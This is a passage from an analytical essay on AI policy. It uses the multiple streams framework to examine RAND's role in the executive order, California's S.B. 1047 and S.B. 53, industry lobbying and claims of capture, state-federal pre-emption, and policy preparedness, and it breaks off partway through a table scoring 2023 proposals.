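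Engagement also falls well short of adoption. A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an assistant, was curious. For a law to follow, a legislator still has to decide that the problem is serious, accept a particular remedy, introduce a bill, and win a majority and the governor's signature. The experiment is good evidence about softening up, but it measured none of these later steps. A non-partisan think tank offering a free webinar may also get a warmer reception than a company or campaign group asking for a vote.

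Schiff's (2022) dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, which includes the experiment, concluded that the early American AI agenda was "primarily expert-driven". This suggests that people who could present themselves as experts had an unusually good chance of reaching legislators.

### A research organisation: RAND and the executive order

RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s, is the best-known example of a think tank helping to write AI rules. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements for developers of powerful models. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House before joining RAND in 2022.

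This is stronger evidence of research uptake than a citation, because there is an account of the drafting and a former official led the organisation that gave the advice. RAND also chose its venue well. An executive order needs no majority in Congress, so a few officials can put a specialist's suggestion into the text within months.

But the evidence does not show what RAND changed. Other researchers and companies had publicly proposed compute thresholds earlier in 2023, and it is unclear who chose 10^26 operations. White House officials may already have wanted reporting duties and gone to RAND for the details. In that case RAND specified the alternative without setting the agenda, which is what Kingdon would expect of specialists. An executive order was also a weak venue, since President Trump could revoke it in January 2025 without a vote in Congress.

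### A legislator: Scott Wiener in California

A think tank needs a legislator to introduce a bill. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 and carried it through both houses before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for a report on how to govern frontier models. Wiener rewrote his next bill, S.B. 53, to follow the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

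S.B. 53 left out the shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. Wiener was thus a political entrepreneur in Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer's sense, because he gave up parts of a bill to get it passed. Researchers had supplied most of the ideas in both bills. Wiener found out which of them the governor would sign into law, and tried again after the governor vetoed the first bill.

Wiener's case is a good example of persistence, but it can't show how much depended on him personally. New York passed a similar law the same year with different sponsors. If he had retired after the veto, another Californian legislator might have picked up the academics' report, though probably not as quickly.

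### A company: Mistral and the EU AI Act

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advocated for the French AI company Mistral. Two experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* independently mentioned him. They said that he had been known as a critic of the technology industry while in government, but then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from regulation. He had a financial interest in the outcome. Wei and colleagues call him a co-founder of the company, while Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describe him as a shareholder and adviser.

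European companies had a good argument to make in the politics stream, since national governments wanted AI companies of their own. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interests. They also said that companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. The companies had some success. The final Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, and its compute threshold is well below the American one.

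### Companies in all three streams

Mistral wanted a change to one law. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) argues more broadly that the largest technology companies influence each stream in Kingdon's framework, and the connections between the streams, mainly to serve their own interests. It treats ChatGPT's release as a focusing event that further concentrated power in these companies.

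In 2023, company heads helped define the problem by signing the statement on extinction, OpenAI and Microsoft proposed licensing and compute thresholds, and companies hired lobbyists while their executives met the British prime minister. A university department or campaign group might do one or two of these things but would rarely have the money or access to do all of them.

Khanal and colleagues add a fourth stream, for technology. AI companies decide which systems to build and when to release them to the public, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and governments then have to respond.

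A later article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), calls such companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they are prominent in all the streams, have influence at every stage from setting the agenda to carrying out a policy, and work across many policy areas at once. Drug and oil companies also have large lobbying budgets, but they mostly concentrate on rules for their own industry, while Microsoft or Google can have a stake in education, defence, health and competition policy in dozens of countries and may also supply the software that the ministries use. According to the National University of Singapore, where Taeihagh works, the team had expected more clashes between companies and governments but instead saw a growing "symbiosis", as governments came to rely on the companies' AI systems for their own work.

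If this is right, Kingdon's assumption that the streams develop largely independently needs adjusting. A company that helps define the problem, proposes a solution and builds relationships with politicians has less need to wait for the streams to meet. Khanal and colleagues therefore argue that such companies can change how policy windows emerge.

The concept describes the companies' abilities better than their achievements. It is presented as an ideal type, which real companies only approximate, and its effects as limited by institutions and politics. OpenAI and Microsoft both asked for licensing in the United States in 2023, at the height of public attention, and Congress did not enact it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies usually get their way. They may never have wanted licensing very much, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation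 in public are much less supportive in private. But this explanation makes the theory hard to test, because any defeat can then be counted as a hidden victory. The companies also disagree with one another, for example over open models, so they cannot all have won.

### Have companies captured AI policy?

Too much industry influence is usually called regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that companies did not cause is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good law.

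They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. (One interview was with a group, so the true number of people was slightly higher.) By background the interviews break down as follows:

| Background | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Current or former US congressional staff | 2 |
| Academics and researchers | 5 |
| US civil society, including think tanks and a philanthropic foundation | 6 |
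| EU think tanks | 3 |
| UK think tank | 1 |

The researchers did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9. Because the experts worked from a prepared list, the counts indicate which items they recognised as important, not how much effect each one had.

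Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence industry already had. Opponents of licensing warned that large companies wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors, but most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Only three talked about market competition. One economist said in an interview that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI asked for licences to protect itself from start-ups, but doesn't refute it.

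Wei and colleagues also report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. They report that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Such access is a means of influence, but it is not evidence that any senator changed position.

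Some of the experts interviewed thought that companies set the agenda for regulation when they announced voluntary safety policies. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. The safety frameworks that California and New York now require fit this pattern, because several developers were already publishing them. The companies thus supplied a solution that was technically feasible and tolerable in cost, since they had already tried it and paid for it.

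Whether that is capture depends on what the public interest required. A binding duty is worth more than a voluntary policy, which a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient. But if legislators would otherwise have demanded outside audits or prior approval, the voluntary policies may have helped the companies avoid stricter rules.

### Counting influence in the news and in public comments

Birhane and colleagues are much more certain than Wei's interviewees that capture is a problem, and say policymakers and the public should treat it as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political contributions, retaliation against whistleblowers, funding of research, and "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and 75 were Reuters articles from around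 the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles they had none in common. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of readers might have agreed on a different list. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that the researchers had shared and in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles.

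Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure how far capture occurs. It also includes behavior that would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. For example, an executive who complains to a reporter about unfair rules is "playing victim" on the list of mechanisms, whether or not any official listens. The study is a useful catalogue of what companies try and of the arguments that officials hear most often, but it cannot show which attempts succeeded.

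Public comments on proposed federal rules show more directly what companies tell regulators. In one theory of capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

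In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Organisations of all kinds commonly cited their own work, but 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Thirteen of these commenters were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

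Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. The companies may still have used other methods of influence. A company that can meet with the official has less need to cite sources in its comments. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

A citation also doesn't guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues mention a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments to protect their rules in court. This is close to the symbolic use of research, and a researcher who counted such citations as evidence of impact would usually be wrong.

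### The dispute over philanthropic funding

In 2023 critics made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That October, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service used Open Philanthropy's money to pay the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In its December article on the executive order, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

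The critics said the funding drew officials' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also saw a conflict of interest, because the funders had ties to companies that might benefit from licensing. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon answered that it did not direct its fellows' work or promote a particular policy agenda. Its defenders can add that Congress has long relied on fellows paid by outside organisations because it has little money for technical staff. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some government roles are unfunded or require third-party funding, and that companies help fill the gap. Without philanthropic money, more of the outside experts in Congress might be paid by companies.

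The record supports parts of both positions. The grants and placements did put people concerned about catastrophic risk in offices working on AI, but it is much harder to show that a fellow changed a bill because of who paid the salary. The charge of self-interest also fits the policy outcome badly, because Congress did not enact licensing and the order that RAND worked on mostly required developers to hand over information. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation, the opposite of what the critics feared.

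Horizon's answer does not fully address the charge about attention, because a funder does not need to give instructions if it chooses people who already share its concerns. The same staffer said companies do this with academics by supporting researchers whose sincere beliefs suit them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. A philanthropy can do the same, even with good intentions. Its influence would then be mostly conceptual, affecting which dangers officials think about first, and neither the text of a law nor a list of grants would show how large it was.

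A company's managers are expected to earn money from the policies they promote, whereas a foundation usually gives money away without a return. The lack of a return makes corruption less likely, but it does not make the foundation's judgement representative of the public's. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise inside government. If Congress paid for its own specialists, it would depend less on either kind of funder, though it would still have to choose whom to hire.

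## How the first window narrowed, 2024 to early 2026

By the start of 2024, people who wanted rules for frontier AI had funding, allies in government and proposals they had discussed publicly for a year. Two years later, President Trump had revoked the American executive order, the international summits had dropped "safety" from their name, and the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Yet California and New York passed laws on frontier models in the same period. These events are hard to explain if there was only one policy window and it closed.

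### Why policy windows close

In Kingdon's account, a window can close after success, after failure, or because attention fades. It can close even if the problem remains, because officials who have acted tend to turn to something else. Britain's summit and safety institute may have had this effect, because ministers could point to them as action without proposing a law.

A change of personnel can close a window even if the problem is as visible as before. A window may also close because nobody has a suitable proposal ready, or, in the words of the Commons Library, an online library for campaigners, because "no single alternative emerges". The 2023 proposals for AI licensing came close to this, since supporters meant different things by "licensing" and had no agreed test of safety.

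Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows for major policy change close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to another problem. By that standard, the window after ChatGPT was fairly productive.

Windows also differ in size. Haacke (2021), in *Foreign Policy Entrepreneurs, Policy Windows, and "Pragmatic Engagement"*, criticises other scholars for treating them as if they all offered the same opportunity. He quotes the political scientist John Keeler, who thought a window's size depends mainly on how strong the government's mandate is and how severe the crisis is. The 2023 window was small on both counts, because neither Biden nor Sunak had won an election on AI and there had been no AI disaster.

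A fair test of whether a window has closed needs evidence other than a bill's failure, such as new officials who openly reject the goal or an organised opposition that did not exist before. Otherwise any failed bill could be explained by saying that the window had closed. Mucciaroni makes this sort of objection to the theory, arguing that it is hard to falsify because the political environment consists of the people in power, so whatever they take up must by definition have had a favourable environment.

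### S.B. 1047 and the veto

California's S.B. 1047 was the most ambitious American bill on frontier AI in 2024. It dealt with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons (KTVU, *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

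State Senator Scott Wiener's bill gave people who did not worry about catastrophe a reason to support it, because it would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cloud with cheap access for researchers and start-ups. This provision probably helped keep the bill's sponsors together. They included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigned for the bill as a way to hold large technology companies accountable. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it.

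The opponents were just as varied. The Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, and *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) also lists companies that were not among the market leaders and academics who favoured open-source models. Most of these critics still opposed the bill after Wiener made substantial concessions. Leicht, a policy specialist who shares many of the safety advocates' concerns, thought the fight had left an organised opposition whose members now knew each other and knew which arguments worked.

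The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed it by 41 to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
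- It ignored how people use a model. A large system would face strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- It did not rest on enough empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Newsom's first two objections were that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much. They are consistent if he wanted rules based on actual risk instead of model size. However, rules based on use are poorly suited to the dangers the bill addressed, because someone planning a biological attack would not disclose that purpose. Wiener's bill was meant to make developers look for such dangers before release.

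Newsom agreed that there was a problem to solve, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe." He also thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. In Kingdon's terms, he accepted the condition as a problem but rejected the proposed solution.

Newsom's veto message was a public justification, so it may have left out some of his reasons. He opened it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had heard from businesses that wanted a veto. He could also point out that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, on more specific and familiar risks. This is close to Kingdon's first reason why windows close, because after signing so many AI bills he could reject one without appearing to neglect the subject.

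In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle, who directed one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, said that the veto "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity" for responsible guardrails. The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, still promised to keep working on legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

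### How the idea came back as S.B. 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report emphasised transparency and proposed that independent experts test models for safety and vulnerabilities. Newsom signed S.B. 53 three months later.

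The new bill requires much less. Its main requirements are safety frameworks and incident reports, and it applies only to developers, whereas S.B. 1047 also included obligations for computing providers and auditors.

The first version of S.B. 53 did not require developers to hire an outside evaluator. Legislators added this requirement in July 2025, a month after the experts' report came out, and removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The timing suggests that the report helped get the requirement into the bill but was not enough to keep it there. New York's RAISE Act also started with compulsory outside evaluation, which met fierce opposition, and ended with a disclosure requirement instead.

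The origin of the transparency duties is harder to trace. The experts recommended them, but several companies already published safety frameworks. Anthropic also proposed its own model legislation, centred on disclosure by the largest developers, while state legislators were debating their bills. S.B. 53 is not a copy of that proposal, since it includes security measures the proposal lacked. But the experts and at least one large company were recommending similar things at the same time, so the law's text alone cannot show whom legislators were following.

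S.B. 53 still does little about the small models Newsom had warned about. It did more to meet his demand for evidence, since he had appointed the experts himself, and it dropped the duties companies disliked most. Some of the report's effect may therefore have been symbolic in Weiss's sense, giving Newsom a respectable reason to sign a milder bill that he might have accepted anyway.

### A new administration in Washington

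The change in Washington was much more abrupt. In early December 2024, Leicht warned that Biden's executive order was in danger because its supporters had failed to protect it from party politics. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the federal requirement that developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. This is a simple example of Kingdon's change of personnel. The officials who had cared about the problem had left, although nothing had happened to make the models safer.

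The new officials also described AI differently. CSIS writes that the administration consistently steered policy towards deregulation and winning a race with China. By the time the third international summit met in Paris in February 2025, France had already renamed it the AI Action Summit. Vice President J.D. Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. India called the next meeting, in 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Vance used a problem broker's method. The 2023 statement on extinction had put AI in the same category as nuclear war, and he moved it into the category of economic growth, where safety rules look like an obstacle.

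Governments changed the vocabulary of AI safety more than the work itself. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the American centre kept its agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by mid-2026 it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by attacking "red tape and onerous regulation", yet it also calls for better evaluations of AI and for the government to lead in assessing the national security risks of frontier models. CSIS found few concrete details of how the administration would do this.

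Washington still had a group of specialists and some voluntary agreements, but the legal duty was gone. This supports Leicht's view that the safety institutes were the main success of the first window, since they drew less opposition than binding rules. That success was limited, however, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement. In Britain, Leicht judged that the new Labour government was mostly keeping its predecessor's commitments on safety. The EU still had its law, though he thought it had used up a lot of political goodwill in the member states that matter most for AI.

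### Attempts to override the states

The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop state laws through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of Trump's priorities. Supporters were using the kind of decision coupling that had worked for Reagan's budget, placing a disputed measure inside a bill that the majority badly wanted to pass. But Congress dropped the moratorium. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act while Congress was still debating the moratorium.

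The White House then used its existing powers against state AI laws. The Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, and that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state rules interfered with its work. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous" ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the same month.

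An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges, and lasting pre-emption would need Congress. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state laws on AI. By then two states had frontier AI laws, and Illinois passed another within months.

### How AI became a party issue

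AI did not start as a partisan subject, though Trump's revocation of a Democratic president's order makes it look like one. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied why the parties cooperated on AI in the states between 2019 and 2022 and what started to divide them. They surveyed state legislators and examined four cases in which a state passed a law regulating AI.

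For the survey, researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2 per cent. They came from 44 states, not including California. The respondents resembled state legislators overall in most ways, though 65 per cent were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all legislators. People who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

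Almost two-thirds of the respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two views, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that they would not be too difficult to address. The parties disagreed about methods. Formal regulation was chosen by 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Fifty-one per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought that the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

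The survey is better evidence of where the parties disagree than of where they agree, because it sampled only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap between the parties has to be around 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The cases show legislators acting on these views:

| State and year | What the law did | Vote |
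|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the records of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | First required notice and consent when AI analyses video interviews for jobs, then reports on applicants' race | Bipartisan at first, then some Republican opposition |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their use of AI and report the results | Along party lines |
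| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Bipartisan, with Republicans divided |

From this evidence, Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger party conflict. One is the definition of the problem. The Idaho bill originally required proof that the tools were free of bias, which led to an argument about whether racial bias existed. Its Republican sponsor then presented it as a transparency bill, and the opposition disappeared. Another is the policy tool. In Illinois, Republicans who had accepted a duty to inform applicants objected to a duty to report data.

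The participants matter too. In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the restrictions on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. But industry sometimes supports regulation. In Idaho, a trade association of bail insurers helped draft the bill because the new tools threatened its members' business.

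The last trigger is the policy subsystem, the network of committees, interest groups and specialists around an established subject such as policing or insurance. AI can fall under many subsystems, so advocates can choose the one where their proposal will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which differs from choosing a venue such as a court or a legislature. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from being only about crime.

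These explanations overlap, and none is enough alone. Colorado's insurance law required only testing and reporting, without enforcement, and still split the parties completely, while the stricter facial recognition law attracted Republican votes. Four cases cannot show which trigger matters most. All four became law, so the study offers little evidence about bills that failed because of party conflict, and none of the four concerned frontier models.

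The authors suspect that some early cooperation was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted mild rules because the rules implicitly approved the use of AI, while Democrats accepted them as a first step towards stronger ones. Such an agreement would last only until someone proposed the next step. The authors also expected it to weaken as AI companies learned to coordinate their lobbying across the states. This account would help explain the change in Washington, but it fits S.B. 1047 less well, because a Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill that had passed the state Senate almost unanimously. Leicht notes that the bill's supporters came from across the political spectrum.

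### One window or several

The evidence that a window closed is strongest for the federal executive, where new officials took over and said openly that they had other priorities. In Congress, a window for a binding law on frontier models probably never fully opened. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI bills from the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, so members had both interest and ideas. But they could not agree on rules for frontier developers or, in 2025, on stopping the states from making their own.

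Advocates still had an opportunity in the states after the federal one closed. Federal inaction may have helped them, since Newsom had named it as a reason for California to act alone. His veto also brought the subject back, because he had promised to work with the legislature and commissioned a report that would appear while it was in session. This resembles Kingdon's predictable windows more than the sudden attention of 2023. Newsom may have opened a second, smaller window after the first one closed.

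California, New York and Illinois, the states that used the window, were not typical. All three had Democratic governors, and they passed laws milder than S.B. 1047. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 after both chambers had approved it, and a different governor might have signed it. One veto is not enough to tell whether California's political climate had turned against strict rules or Newsom just preferred a lighter bill.

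## Preparing proposals before a crisis

State Senator Scott Wiener got S.B. 53 signed a year after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, partly because he already had that bill to narrow. He would probably have needed longer if he had started drafting only when Newsom became willing to sign something. Kingdon's theory implies that this is normal and that governments in a crisis mostly adopt proposals that already exist. If so, specialists may do their most useful work on AI policy in years when few politicians are paying attention to it.

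### Why preparation should matter

Specialists usually take longer to develop a proposal than attention to a problem lasts, so officials who want to act quickly have to choose from proposals that already exist. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention may grow and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists, in which case a prepared proposal also helps to keep the policy window open.

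*The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes the policy analyst from whom Kingdon took his image of surfers. The analyst said that people who aren't ready to paddle when the big wave comes won't ride it.

The economist Milton Friedman made nearly the same argument two years before Kingdon's book. In a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

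Friedman thought that books had changed few minds and credited experience instead, including inflation, high taxes, the Vietnam War and the Soviet Union's disappointing record. Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly, and Ronald Reagan won in 1980 with what Friedman considered essentially the same programme. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals had stayed in the policy stream while the politics changed.

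Having proposals ready may be necessary for change, but it is clearly not enough. Milton Friedman's 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom* listed fourteen government activities that he considered unjustified, such as tariffs and price supports. Twenty years later, the government had ended only one of them, the peacetime draft, and in many of the others it had moved further from his principles.

### What makes a proposal ready

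A minister cannot adopt a research paper. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a career guide, points out that getting the details right, negotiating between agencies and drafting language that holds up are often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas. A proposal that officials could use at short notice would have:

- drafted text, with the definitions, duties and penalties written as they would appear in the law;
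- legal authority, meaning either an existing statute that allows the measure or a bill that would create the power;
- a host agency with the staff to run it, or a plan for building one;
- an estimate of what it would cost the government and the companies it covers;
- a political sponsor who is willing to spend time and favours on it.

The proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers met most of these conditions in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, had published a draft under Biden's executive order. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock estimate in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that about five companies would each have had to email the bureau once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives, however, disputed Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as the legal basis. After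 Biden, the rule's sponsor, left office, Trump revoked the order and the government abandoned the draft.

Readiness can therefore disappear in a day, but a later sponsor can still use the text and the cost estimate. Brookings adds that windows can close before there is enough evidence for workable solutions, which is another reason to start testing early.

### Consumer finance and surveillance

A consumer finance agency is perhaps the best-known recent example of a proposal made before a crisis. In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, called for a Financial Product Safety Commission in *Unsafe at Any Rate*, an article in the journal *Democracy*. She wrote that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but a family could refinance with a mortgage that had the same chance of putting them on the street. The comparison treated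 loans as consumer products, for which Americans already had a safety regulator.

The article galvanised consumer groups, according to American Banker's *Birth of a New Kind of Regulator*. John Edwards, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, included the idea in his platform, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. The financial crisis peaked in the autumn of 2008. By August 2009, both houses of Congress were considering bills in committee to create Warren's commission, and the Obama administration had proposed its own version, according to *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009). In July 2010, Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

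This is good evidence for preparation, but the proposal was less ready than people tend to remember. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so those pending in August 2009 had been introduced that January at the earliest, after the worst of the crisis. The proposal had no host agency either. CFPB (2011) shows that a year after Obama signed the law, Warren was still helping to set up the new bureau as an adviser to the Treasury Secretary. When the crisis came, she had a clear argument, a familiar model and organised supporters. That was enough because Congress took almost two years to finish its response. A proposal that had to pass in two months would have needed much more.

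Warren's influence is easier to establish than most. *Democracy* says the administration based its agency on the article. The claim makes the magazine look good, but it cites the *Wall Street Journal* and *Time* in support. The administration also chose Warren to help build the agency, which makes the claim more credible.

Congress moved much faster after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Forty-five days later, President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Law enforcement officials had wanted some of these powers for years. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, the Clinton administration had asked for broader use of "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and Congress had refused. The much larger attack in 2001 changed the politics, and Congress accepted largely the same proposal,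 allowing roving wiretaps in intelligence investigations.

### Do governments learn from disasters?

Both cases ended in major laws, which is one reason people still cite them. A fair test would also include crises after which little happened. Thomas Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) comes closer to this. It compares American policy on aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes.

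Birkland distinguishes paying attention to a disaster from learning from it. Officials can talk about a disaster for months without changing policy, or pass a law without understanding what went wrong. He found that disasters put problems on the agenda, but that new policy also depends on conditions such as news coverage, public concern and groups that already campaign on the subject. In his earlier work, an organised community of scientists and engineers could explain earthquake damage and recommend building standards. The equivalent community for hurricanes was much weaker, and members of Congress talked mostly about hurricane relief.

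He was also sceptical of official "lessons learned" reports. In a later article he called many of them "fantasy documents", which agencies write quickly to show that they are doing something, often before anyone knows whether the recommendations address the causes. His case studies do not show how often disasters lead to learning, but they suggest that it happens more often where specialists were at work before the disaster, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

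### Scoring a list from April 2023

For AI, a list of proposals with a known publication date allows a more direct test, because nobody could have chosen its contents with later laws in mind. On 17 April 2023, a month before Altman's Senate hearing, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), a list of measures that he thought would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. None was detailed enough to implement immediately, though experts had begun to draft the details of most.

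The table counts binding rules and government programmes, federal or state, adopted after the list appeared. "Partly" means a government adopted one element, or adopted the measure and later dropped it. "No" means nothing comparable appears among the main federal actions and state laws on frontier AI, so a minor provision in a large spending bill could have been missed.

| Idea | Anything like it by late 2026? |
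|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Partly. A January 2025 rule covered the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. |
| Security features on advanced chips | No |
| Tracking advanced chips and licensing large clusters | Partly. Biden's order required reports on large clusters until January 2025, but no licence. |
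| Tracking and licensing frontier models | Partly. The same order required reports on large training runs, but no licence. |
| Information security requirements | Partly. California makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased models, without setting a standard. |
| Safety testing, including an independent audit | Yes, in Illinois |
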